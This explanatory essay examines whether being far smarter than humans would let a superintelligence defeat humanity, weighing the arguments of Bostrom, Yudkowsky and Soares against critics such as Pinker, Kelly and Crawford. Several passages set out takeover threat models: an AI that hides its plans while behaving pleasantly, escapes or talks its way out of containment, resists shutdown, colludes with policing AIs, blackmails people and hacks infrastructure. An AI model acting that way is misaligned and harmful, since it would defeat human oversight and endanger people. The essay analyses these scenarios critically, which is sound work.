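# Does being far more intelligent than humans justify assuming a superintelligence could do almost anything?

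## Where do arguments for AI catastrophe rely on a superintelligence's powers?

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all cognitive domains. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, using the term "ultraintelligent machine" for one that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one and set off an "intelligence explosion" (reprinted in Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety*). Much of the subject's current vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

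Many researchers think a superintelligence could destroy humanity or permanently take control away from it. The research leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades, are among the most pessimistic. In MIRI's *The Problem*, they put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon. Arguments of this kind often focus on what goals the machine would have. They also need a claim about what it could do, which may take up only a sentence.

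### The argument in four premises

Stripped down, the standard argument runs:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals conflict with ours.
3. It can get its way against human opposition.
4. If it gets its way, the result is a catastrophe for humanity.

According to premise 3, a machine far more intelligent than humans would therefore be able to take control against human opposition. The other premises could all be true even if this one were false, because such a machine could exist and have goals that would ruin us, but fail to achieve them.

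Philosophers usually work with a longer version by Joe Carlsmith. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) restates it as six labelled claims about the world by 2070. Possibility and Incentives expand premise 1: people will be able to build "relevantly powerful" AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so. Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking expand premise 2: well-behaved systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans. Disempowerment, the claim that this problem will scale until humanity has lost all control, corresponds to premise 3, and Catastrophe corresponds to premise 4.

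Carlsmith's version does not match the four-premise form exactly, because power appears in it twice, in the phrase "relevantly powerful" and in Disempowerment. Thorstad therefore lists under Possibility the doubt that anyone could, by 2070, build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity. In the four-premise form, that doubt belongs at least as much under premise 3.

Critics can reject any of the argument's premises. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, allows that someone might question even the last one, by expecting the AI systems to create a good future of their own accord. Thorstad disputes premise 2 by targeting instrumental convergence, the thesis that power helps with so many different goals that a wide range of agents will pursue it. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with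 it. He says the argument needs to show that many intelligent agents would pursue power to a degree that, "if successful", would permanently disempower humanity. By including "if successful", he sets aside the separate question of whether they would succeed, which is premise 3.

MIRI also divide the danger into a claim about motive and a claim about ability, "ASI will be able to destroy us" (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence), and argue for each separately. Other papers treat the claim about ability more briefly. An earlier MIRI paper, the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), argues by analogy that because human intelligence let us develop tools and strategies for controlling our environment, a superintelligent system could likely develop its own. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), which weighs the danger of misaligned AI against that of people misusing aligned AI, finds it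 plausible that a sufficiently intelligent system could dominate humanity, and then defines the systems it discusses as capable of doing so. That is fair in a paper about a different question, but it doesn't support premise 3.

Definitions can also include some of a superintelligence's powers without marking them as assumptions. MIRI define ASI as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, "including economic, scientific, and military ones", so anyone who grants that such a system exists has already granted that it is better than humans at war. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), by contrast, requires only systems that perform many important tasks at or above human level, so most of a superintelligence's supposed powers would still have to be argued for.

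*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) used several language models to break down what guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast had said about AI risk into separate premises. Loss of control dominates the pessimistic side of the debate on existential risk. Fourteen arguments, from twelve speakers, involve a misaligned superintelligence whose goals have no place for humans. Disagreements between optimists and pessimists stem from a causal claim 40 percent of the time, a forecast 26 percent of the time and values 11 percent of the time. Premise 3 is a causal claim, and speakers left about a third of such claims unspoken across all the AI topics in the study. These percentages are rough because podcast guests are not a representative sample and the models had to infer the unspoken premises.

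### Three ways for a mind to be better

"More intelligent" can mean several things, and Bostrom separates three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. An accountant with this kind of speed could close a company's yearly books in a morning. Her books would be no better than another good accountant's, but she would have the rest of the year free.

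A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group. For example, no single engineer could design an airliner, but a company with thousands of them can. Adding minds helps most when the work can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would.

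A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better, so it can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. Bostrom compares this difference to the one between humans and other animals. A dog that waited on a station platform every day for ten years would get no closer to reading the timetable, and neither would a hundred dogs.

The forms of superintelligence differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the kinds of task each is good at from the start. He thinks they have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. If he is right, a defender of premise 3 can begin with whichever form seems most likely to arrive, without first settling whether machines will think better than we do or only faster.

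### Six superpowers and a decisive strategic advantage

None of this yet amounts to power. Bostrom fills the gap with what he calls cognitive superpowers, strategically important tasks at which a system far outperforms everyone else. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, lists the six he thinks would matter most to an AI taking control of the world:

| Cognitive superpower | What the system would use it for |
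|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

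Bostrom uses "superpower" only for an ability that substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. A system that beats every individual hacker would therefore not necessarily have the hacking superpower.

A system could start with only some of the six superpowers. If it were very good at AI research, it could build the social skills it lacked, and Bostrom's outline of a takeover depends on this. In his outline, researchers make a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It comes to drive most of its own improvement and perhaps acquires whatever superpowers were missing. Then it prepares in secret, behaving pleasantly and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans to remove opposition.

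Because the bar for a superpower is that high, few people would deny that a system with several at once could do enormous damage. It is harder to justify the earlier step from "more intelligent than any human" to "better at hacking than everyone else on Earth put together".

The superpowers would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises Bostrom's view that a project gains this advantage when it becomes sufficiently more capable than its rivals. The pace of progress therefore matters a good deal. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead. Such a lead may matter little while everyone is improving slowly, but if systems go from roughly human level to far beyond it within that time, the runner-up could still be far inferior when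 the leader gets there.

Grace notes that great capability does not guarantee the advantage. All the copies of one AI program might together outdo the rest of humanity's efforts and still not be a contender for world domination, because different owners could control different copies. Her notes also include a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that new technologies usually spread, and that small groups that hold one usually sell or lease it before it can make them dominant. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

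### The step in a worked scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and its president, rely heavily on the step from far greater intelligence to the ability to do almost anything in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", they have to explain how software on a server could harm anyone.

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes an AI that starts modestly, by getting money and paying people to act for it, or by stealing secrets and blackmailing them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a loose precedent, a language model with its own account on the social network X that asked for funds to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations from its audience. Next, the AI breaks into the systems that run critical infrastructure, which gives it leverage over governments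 and companies. Control of machinery and robots then gives it a physical presence.

Up to this point in the scenario, the AI uses Bostrom's social manipulation and hacking, in forms that human criminals already practise. Yudkowsky and Soares decline to say how the AI wins the open conflict that follows. They compare the situation to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves. Likewise, they call the details of the future a "hard call" and the outcome an "easy call". They expect new technology, particularly very small machines, to supply much of the AI's strength, but their forecast of human defeat does not depend on any one invention.

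### Three readings of "arbitrary powers"

When critics complain that such a scenario hands the machine arbitrary powers, the phrase can have three meanings:

- (a) The superintelligence could do anything at all, physical law included.
- (b) It could do anything physically possible, quickly and from any starting position.
- (c) It could find some route to defeating humanity from a realistic starting position, even if nobody can name the route today.

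Almost nobody defends (a). On the companion page to "We'd Lose", Yudkowsky and Soares list "a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics" among the objections the chapter discusses. Defenders more often cite physics in support of their argument. A review of the book in Lawfare says one reason to take premise 1 seriously is that no physical law keeps silicon minds below biological ones. In their online essay *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares reason from machinery that living cells already contain, but grant that engineers can't necessarily build everything that is physically possible.

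The dispute concerns (b) and (c), and chess illustrates the difference. Stockfish beats any human from the normal opening position, which is analogous to (c). No program can win with a bare king against a king and queen, and (b) would require something like that. Accepting (b) means accepting (c), at least if defeating humanity is physically possible, but someone can accept (c) and still think (b) absurd. A realistic assumption is that the system starts as software on computers that people own, power and can at first switch off. It has an internet connection and some users, but no army or factories.

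As worded, Premise 3 claims only (c). Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point when explaining their book's ending, where they say it does not matter how close a superintelligence could push its technology to the limits of physical possibility. MIRI likewise write that an ASI could attempt many takeover approaches at once and that "only one of them needs to work". Some of their imagery is closer to (b), such as self-replicating machinery that makes the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. But they concede that experiments and test cycles would slow down a fast-thinking civilisation, which someone who fully accepted (b) would have no reason to do.

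Objections can be divided in the same way. The psychologist Steven Pinker most directly challenges (b) when he complains that people treat intelligence as a miraculous elixir. The AI researcher Yann LeCun disputes (c) in the podcast interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed. He expects that people will have AI assistants at least as smart as any system trying to manipulate them, and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for any single actor to keep a decisive lead.

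## What is wrong, according to critics, with assuming such powers?

Critics of premise 3 are attacking a view that people do hold. *The Power of Intelligence*, an essay on the limits of superintelligence, notes that people often assume, without saying so, that such a system's power "will be practically unbounded". One reason is that there seems to be ample headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance.

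Steven Pinker thinks the word "superintelligence" describes nothing that will ever exist. The technology writer Kevin Kelly says intelligence isn't something anyone can simply increase. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, complains that nobody explains how the machine would win, and several recent critics add that no evidence could ever show that it wouldn't. Answering one of these objections often doesn't answer the others.

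### Does "superintelligence" describe anything?

In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022), the first round of an exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Pinker finds most definitions of general intelligence either circular or mystical. "Smarter than humans in every way", for example, leaves "smarter" unexplained. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. On that definition, whether a behaviour is intelligent depends on the goal and the environment. A basketball strategy that is clever for a team trying to win is stupid if the team is trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concludes that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments", and he expects engineers to keep building better gadgets without ever producing one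 superior all-purpose mind.

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence, but argued that almost anyone would apply the word to a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster. Pinker was not persuaded, and said that "Einstein was no Einstein" in many areas.

In the second round of the debate, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker sharpened the objection by comparing superintelligence to Superman's powers. He grants that people can define both and would recognise either if they met it. But no known physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and near-invulnerability together, and the fact that steroids make athletes stronger doesn't mean that more steroids would make them fly. In his view, "superintelligence" is likewise a list of imagined abilities without a mechanism that would deliver them together.

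Pinker has long defended the idea of general intelligence in people, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked him why it couldn't extend beyond the human range. He answered that IQ measures differences among humans but doesn't explain how minds work, just as a consumer magazine's overall rating of a car doesn't explain how engines work. If high scores were enough, he added, superintelligence would have existed in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any human.

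Aaronson replied that Pinker had conflated whether something can exist with whether we could recognise it. We could recognise a perpetual motion machine, though presumably nobody can build one, whereas nobody could even say what would count as a square circle. We could also recognise a superintelligence, and Aaronson sees nothing in physics or logic that would prevent one from existing. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal, be carried around and run on very little energy. Evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory, so it would be odd if it had come close to the physical limit of intelligence.

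Aaronson also imagined a 19th-century sceptic who doubts that one device could let people talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar, order food and do difficult calculations. The list would have looked as arbitrary as Superman's powers, yet a single mechanism, the digital computer, does all of it. Pinker replied with the example of the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which forecasters promised in the 1960s but which never arrived, because it would have been very hard to make and hardly worth having. He also pointed to driving, which seems simple but had not been solved despite huge investment. Aaronson thought these objections were about timescale. The sceptic would have given computer designers sound practical advice about a job that would take a century, but would still have been wrong to call the finished device incoherent.

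Aaronson's conceptual argument is stronger than Pinker's, which leaves Pinker's objection as a forecast about engineering. Part of that forecast has held up poorly. In 2022 Pinker observed that nobody was using GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, to answer email or write legal briefs. Three years later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who are also critical of predictions of catastrophe, described millions of people using AIs every day in situations absent from the training data. That looks more like one mechanism with many uses, but Pinker's gadgets exist too. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport notes that the systems that beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars through crowded streets have very little to do with language models.

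Showing that superintelligence is recognisable doesn't establish much about its power. Aaronson conceded that his sped-up geniuses would still be limited in their ability to manipulate the physical world. Peter Gerdes, a commenter on the second round, applied Pinker's worry to premise 3. He wrote that it is hard to find a good argument that a machine with superb powers of deduction would be more than "just kinda a really really smart guy", and that such a person would be unlikely to take over the world.

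### Can anyone turn intelligence up?

Kelly set out his objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 post on his blog, The Technium. He thinks people picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, with a mouse low on it, a genius high on it and plenty of room above. But nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, because each is good at different things. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is unintelligent in most other respects.

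Kelly expects machines to be uneven in the same way. Engineers cannot optimise everything at once, he argues, so a mind built to do every job will do each one worse than a specialised mind would. The result would be a great variety of "extra-human" minds that exceed us in some dimensions and fall short in others. He also argues that intelligence presumably has a limit, since every physical quantity we know of is finite, and he asks what evidence there is "that the limit is not us".

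Kelly's last objection is to "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. He argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. The collider is a bottleneck, a part of the process that faster thinking does not speed up.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this in their book's online supplement. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* they answer "No", and accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they deny that the limits must lie close to the human range. They point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet humans are still far beyond chimpanzees.

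Kelly's squirrel example is a good argument against treating intelligence as a single dial, but a weak one against premise 3. A definition based on superiority in virtually all cognitive domains doesn't need a common scale, because each domain can be compared separately. Humans are still worse than squirrels at remembering acorns, yet we decide what happens to the forest. The trade-off between general and specialised minds also protects us less than Kelly suggests, because an AI that was mediocre at some task could use a specialised program for it, as people do. Kelly himself says that machines as a class outdo any person's physical feats, even though no single machine outdoes an average person at all of them.

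His objection is stronger against Bostrom's outline of a takeover, in which skill at AI research brings the system its other superpowers. If being good at research doesn't readily turn into being good at persuasion, that step could take a long time or fail. Headroom may also vary from task to task. There could be a great deal in hacking and very little in persuading a suspicious person. Neither Kelly's doubt about the maximum nor Aaronson's remarks on the birth canal show which tasks have headroom.

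### What would the machine actually do?

In 2023 Crawford circulated a draft essay, *Wizards and prophets of AI*, which he decided not to publish as it stood. In it, he says pessimists seem to think a superintelligence could do "pretty much anything". In one scenario he quotes, "diamondoid bacteria" infect everyone on Earth and then simultaneously release botulinum toxin. He thinks such scenarios rest on the belief that intelligence approaches omnipotence as it increases, which he finds "not at all obvious".

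He argues that Western empires overwhelmed other civilisations through science, technology, infrastructure and wealth, not raw intelligence. Intelligence produces these advantages when its results compound over generations. Without these, a human is no match for most animals. An AI, however clever, would start without them and would have to succeed at something it had never tried before, which even geniuses rarely do.

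Readers of the draft replied that an AI with internet access starts with all of human knowledge. This covers the science on Crawford's list but not the infrastructure and the wealth, which belong to other people. The machine would have to buy them, steal them or persuade someone to hand them over.

The columnist Ross Douthat makes a similar complaint with a fable about sparrows who want to raise an owl. The sparrows have good reason to worry, because they know what owls do to small birds. Douthat says people who fear superintelligence have no "clear description of the claws and beak", but he adds that this doesn't make their arguments wrong.

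In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) offers an explanation of why no one gives a convincing, detailed description of how a superintelligence could cause human extinction. He argues that any route to extinction a person can describe in detail is by definition one that doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing description would also be dangerous to publish. For example, publishing a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb would prove that a superintelligence could find one, but it would also give everyone the recipe.

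Nielsen says these obstacles exist whether the worry is well-founded or "total baloney". If we should expect vagueness in either case, it is not evidence for or against premise 3. A defender who says "of course we can't tell you how, it's smarter than us" has explained why an argument is missing without supplying one. However, less is missing than Crawford suggests, because Yudkowsky and Soares describe the early stages of their AI's takeover and leave out only the final conflict.

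Nielsen also proposes a way to discuss the danger without assuming godlike powers. He would ask an all-knowing oracle whether there is a simple recipe by which a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could destroy the world. The answer depends on physics and existing technology, not on AI. Something slightly similar happened about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a form of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which very likely poisoned much of the other life on Earth. One would first decide whether such recipes are plausible, and then ask whether a superintelligence could find them. Nielsen suspects the answer to both questions is yes, but he presents this as intuition and says it is by no means obvious that a superintelligence could find a recipe even if one exists.

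### Who has to prove what?

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls their thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Whether that is fair depends on which claim someone is making. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, examine a related dispute about whether AI will transform society at all. They distinguish people who call the transformation inevitable, such as the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge, from people like Bostrom, who call it likely if certain conditions hold. Claiming that it is inevitable requires a much stronger argument.

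The probability of catastrophe by this route is the product of the probabilities of the four premises, each given the ones before it. MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent therefore requires every premise to be more than 90 percent likely, given the ones before it. If the remaining doubt were spread evenly, each premise would have to be about 97 percent likely. MIRI's figure thus requires premise 3 to be close to certain, and the fact that nobody has ruled it out is far from enough to show that.

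The claim that catastrophe cannot be excluded is much easier to defend, because it requires only that nobody has shown any of the premises to be false. But it is also a much weaker claim, and even critics accept it. Kelly puts the chance of a superhuman AI takeover at "greater than zero" and compares it to an asteroid strike. He would support people who watch for asteroids, but he would not base climate policy or city planning on the risk of a strike.

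Kelly's comparison with asteroid strikes makes his case look stronger than it is. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from the record of past impacts. Using that record, a safety researcher who replied to one of Newport's posts put the chance of an extinction-level strike in the next 20 years at one in five million. There is no such record for superintelligence, so Kelly relies on argument as much as his opponents do when he calls a takeover highly unlikely.

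Critics also bear some of the burden of proof. Suppose someone gives premises 1 and 2 even odds each and thinks premise 4 is 90 percent likely. Even if premise 3 has only a one-in-ten chance, the chance of catastrophe is a little over 2 percent. To make that chance negligible by disputing premise 3 alone, a critic would have to show that a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, and pointing out that pessimists haven't explained how it would win is not enough.

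Some people reject assigning probabilities here at all. Crawford thinks this is the main disagreement between the two camps. One side puts a number on everything, while the other believes we are in a state of Knightian uncertainty, where there are too many unknowns for any number to mean much. The physicist David Deutsch considers such numbers irrational. According to Crawford, Yudkowsky compares his own forecast to plotting the path of an approaching asteroid. Crawford replies that orbital mechanics is simple and well understood, while AI is neither. He also says we have to act under uncertainty anyway, so declining to give a number doesn't tell anyone what to do.

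In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport places the burden of proof at an earlier point. He imagines someone telling a bioethics conference how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker expected cloned dinosaurs. The safety researcher answered that a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning one and disagreed mainly about how soon they would succeed. People move a heater away from the curtains without proof that it will start a fire. This is a fair reply to a demand for proof, but both the demand and the reply are about premise 1.

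### Could any evidence count against it?

Crawford lists the ways pessimists expect every precaution to fail. Tests in a sealed environment will miss the crucial problem. If we keep the AI there, it will talk its way out. If we try to turn it off, it will stop us, and if we use other AIs to police it, they will conspire with it. Any of these predictions might be right, but they all assume the AI will succeed because it is smarter than whoever designed the precaution, and that reason could be used to reject any precaution. Crawford calls this a "fully general counterargument", a phrase borrowed from Aaronson.

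A reader of Bostrom's book made the charge more broadly in *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong. The reader complained that Bostrom lists so many paths to disaster that whenever someone rules one out, another appears, and no amount of counterevidence will be enough. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that evidence can still change people's minds about such a theory. Others explained that critics can show the paths to be less probable one at a time, and if all of them come to look implausible, so does the conclusion. Richard Kennaway pointed out that aeroplanes can also fail in many ways, yet nobody calls safety engineering unfalsifiable just because fixing one defect leaves others. The original poster came to accept much of this.

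These replies work when each item on the list has its own evidence. Engineers, for example, have separate evidence about how a fuel pump fails and how a wing fails. The replies don't help when every item depends on a single assumption, as in Crawford's list. In that case, the defender should say in advance how capable the system is and what it starts with, and then ask which obstacles it could overcome. Someone who answers each new obstacle by assuming a smarter machine has changed the claim. It also helps to pick a particular technology and estimate how much work it would take to develop.

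Barnett and his co-authors, who founded a company whose work critics accuse of endangering the world, make the fullest recent case that the pessimists' theory is untestable. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, and argue that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. A reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the insistence on empirical evidence. But Barnett and his co-authors want only a theory that has some evidence behind it, and say it would be unreasonable to demand an existing unfriendly superintelligence as evidence.

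Most of the essay is about premise 2, which concerns what AIs will want. Barnett and colleagues concede a great deal about power. They imagine many generations of genetic engineering for intelligence, and agree that the resulting people "could defeat all the unenhanced humans easily". They dispute how suddenly such power would arrive. They note that Microsoft is too strong for anyone to switch off like a tool but too weak to conquer the world. They expect AIs to spend time in that middle range, where people can spot problems and correct them.

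Other critics writing in 2025 and 2026 say even less against premise 3. Newport's and O'Sullivan's objections concern premise 1. Newport claims that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that self-improvement is a "rhetorical crutch". O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, complains about technology "prophets" who present its arrival as inevitable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, another critical review of the book, says that a superintelligence "could probably kill us".

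Reason's reviewer objects that Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world, so that anything intelligent enough shapes the world by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them. This is a good point about the definition. But the reviewer also says that language models only predict and cannot act in the world, and that claim has not held up. Newport, who has no sympathy for talk of superintelligence, describes how agents built on OpenAI's language models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

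The review's better argument is that markets, societies and ecosystems would respond to what an AI does, and nobody can predict these responses accurately, however fast they think. The AI would therefore be in a contest with many players, and could not solve the world like a puzzle. A natural reply, made in a reader's comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that people prepare for weather they can't predict far ahead, and an expert pinball player keeps the ball out of the parts of the table where its path becomes chaotic. Unpredictability also hampers the AI's human opponents. It rules out perfect control, but an AI could win without that if it coped with surprises better than they did.

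### Which objections reach which reading?

If Pinker were right that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, readings (b) and (c) would describe a machine that will never exist. Aaronson, in his reply, reduces this question to a forecast about engineering, so only progress in engineering can settle it.

Kelly's arguments about colliders and trade-offs count against (b), the claim that the system could quickly do anything physically possible, and especially against the word "quickly". They count against (c), the claim that it could find some route to victory, only if AI systems can't become much better than humans at the skills a takeover would need, or if those skills don't develop together. Researchers can test both conditions by comparing AI systems with the best humans, task by task.

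Crawford's objection applies directly to (c), which by its own wording may rely on a route that nobody can name. The dispute is partly about logic, namely whether anyone can justifiably predict that a superintelligence would win without predicting its moves. It is also partly about evidence of how much a system can do before it controls any wealth or infrastructure. Reason's point that the world would resist also applies to (c), and depends on how strong that resistance would be.

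The charge of untestability defeats (b) as an assumption, because a machine that can do anything possible is assumed from the start to be able to counter every feasible precaution. Reading (c) can avoid the charge if its defenders specify the machine's abilities and starting position before the critics name their obstacles.

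## Does our inability to predict a smarter mind justify expecting anything of it?

The chess comparison behind reading (c) applies to human players too. A novice can't guess a grandmaster's next move, but she can confidently predict who will win.

Yudkowsky calls this state of mind Vingean uncertainty, after Vernor Vinge. According to the entry on it in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, when we think about a sufficiently intelligent program, we become less confident that we can predict its exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

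### What Vinge and Yudkowsky claim

Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that history would reach a similar point when people created minds greater than their own. Extrapolation would fail, and we would no longer be able to understand the world. He called this point a singularity and later wrote about it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993).

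Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the narrower claim that, in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, you could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. The principle doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, because anyone can learn to play it perfectly.

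On its own, Vinge's idea that the world will pass beyond our understanding gives us no more reason to predict a takeover than to predict anything else. Yudkowsky adds the confidence that humans would lose, and Arbital explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours.

That confidence cannot come from the unpredictability, as Arbital shows with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then picks its move at random according to your probabilities. You are as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect different results. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you suspect the move is good for a reason you missed, whereas the same surprise from RandomBlue makes you expect to win sooner. A commenter on *expected creative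 surprises*, Yudkowsky's 2008 essay on the same theme, made the point with an opponent who moves completely at random, whom almost anybody can beat even though nobody can predict the moves.

We expect Deep Blue to win because we already believe it is good at chess. Someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat humanity likewise needs a reason to think it would be capable enough to do so, and our inability to predict its actions is not such a reason.

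### What the chess forecast rests on

In *Belief in Intelligence*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky says he would guess the same next move for Kasparov as for a weaker grandmaster, "Mr. G", and asks what it then means to believe that Kasparov is the better player. He answers that the belief is a prediction that Kasparov will win the game, which Mr. G could prove false by beating him.

He also describes a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive. To predict that, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

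One commenter found nothing strange in this, because anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The commenter added that the forecast in Kasparov's case comes from his track record of beating ordinary masters.

The thermostat also shows how such a forecast can fail. On a cold enough night, the thermostat works perfectly and keeps the heating on, but the room still gets colder because the heater is too weak. Likewise, the best driver in the world cannot drive to an airport on an island that has no bridge. Before predicting success, we need to know that the agent can reach the goal from where it starts, with the means it has.

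We know from many thousands of chess games that a stronger player can win from the normal opening position, and roughly how much stronger the player has to be. This is so well established that nobody thinks to question it. But those games were all played under the same rules, with equal forces at the start. If the stronger player had to start without a queen, we could no longer use that record to predict who would win.

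No superintelligence has ever played against humanity, so premise 3 has no such record to support it. No one knows all the rules either, and the sides would start with very unequal forces. We can take for granted that a chess program tries to win, but the claim that a superintelligence would do so is separate and belongs to premise 2.

### What could replace the track record?

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the domain. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but she knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

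An agent can be uncontainable without being superior. The same Arbital entry notes that a program may surprise us because it searches options that humans find hard to think about, even if it is less competent than we are overall. Yudkowsky thinks this explains most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things.

He reserves the term "strong uncontainability" for an agent that knows facts we don't and can use them in plans we wouldn't recognise as good even if we saw them. The draft article *strong uncontainability* gives the example of cooling a house. Someone from the 10th century might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. If we showed that person the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to expect it to work, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

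The draft gives two arguments for expecting a superintelligence to use methods we could not foresee. The first is that some domains are rich and partly unknown. Human psychology, for example, is complicated, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. The second is historical. People in the 10th century could not have foreseen the methods of the 20th, though they were biologically the same as people then, and it would be a coincidence if ours were the first generation to know all the real laws of the universe.

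We know some domains well enough to confidently rule things out even for a smarter mind, such as turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. The draft adds a weaker argument against faster-than-light travel. We see no sign of aliens, and their absence would be even harder to explain if such travel were possible.

The historical argument is the closest thing here to a track record, and it supports part of what defenders of premise 3 need, because it makes it quite likely that a much more capable mind would have methods we haven't thought of. But the 20th century had air conditioners because of another thousand years of accumulated knowledge, along with power stations and factories, not because people were cleverer. A 10th-century king who obtained and understood the blueprint could not have built or powered one. The comparison therefore doesn't answer Crawford's objection about infrastructure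 and wealth.

Comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains really do differ from ours, is more to the point, but it raises problems of its own.

The openness of the real world also both strengthens and weakens the argument. A perfect tic-tac-toe program can only draw against a competent human. But if the program could turn some of its transistors into a radio and get onto the internet, Yudkowsky suggests, it might offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Leaving the closed game gives the smarter side more ways to win, but it also takes away the evidence that let us forecast the result so confidently. The draft on strong uncontainability asks whether, under the best conditions, anyone's confidence of having sealed an AI inside a computer could be "more like 20% or 80%". That question is open because we have no record comparable to the one we have for chess.

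### How much does failing to think of a route tell us?

We can use Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much the probability of a takeover should change given that nobody has described a convincing route to one.

Suppose you are 50 percent confident that there is a way for a superintelligence to defeat humanity (the numbers here are illustrative). If there is one, people who look for it will miss it 80 percent of the time, and if there isn't, they will always find nothing. You then learn that they have looked and found nothing.

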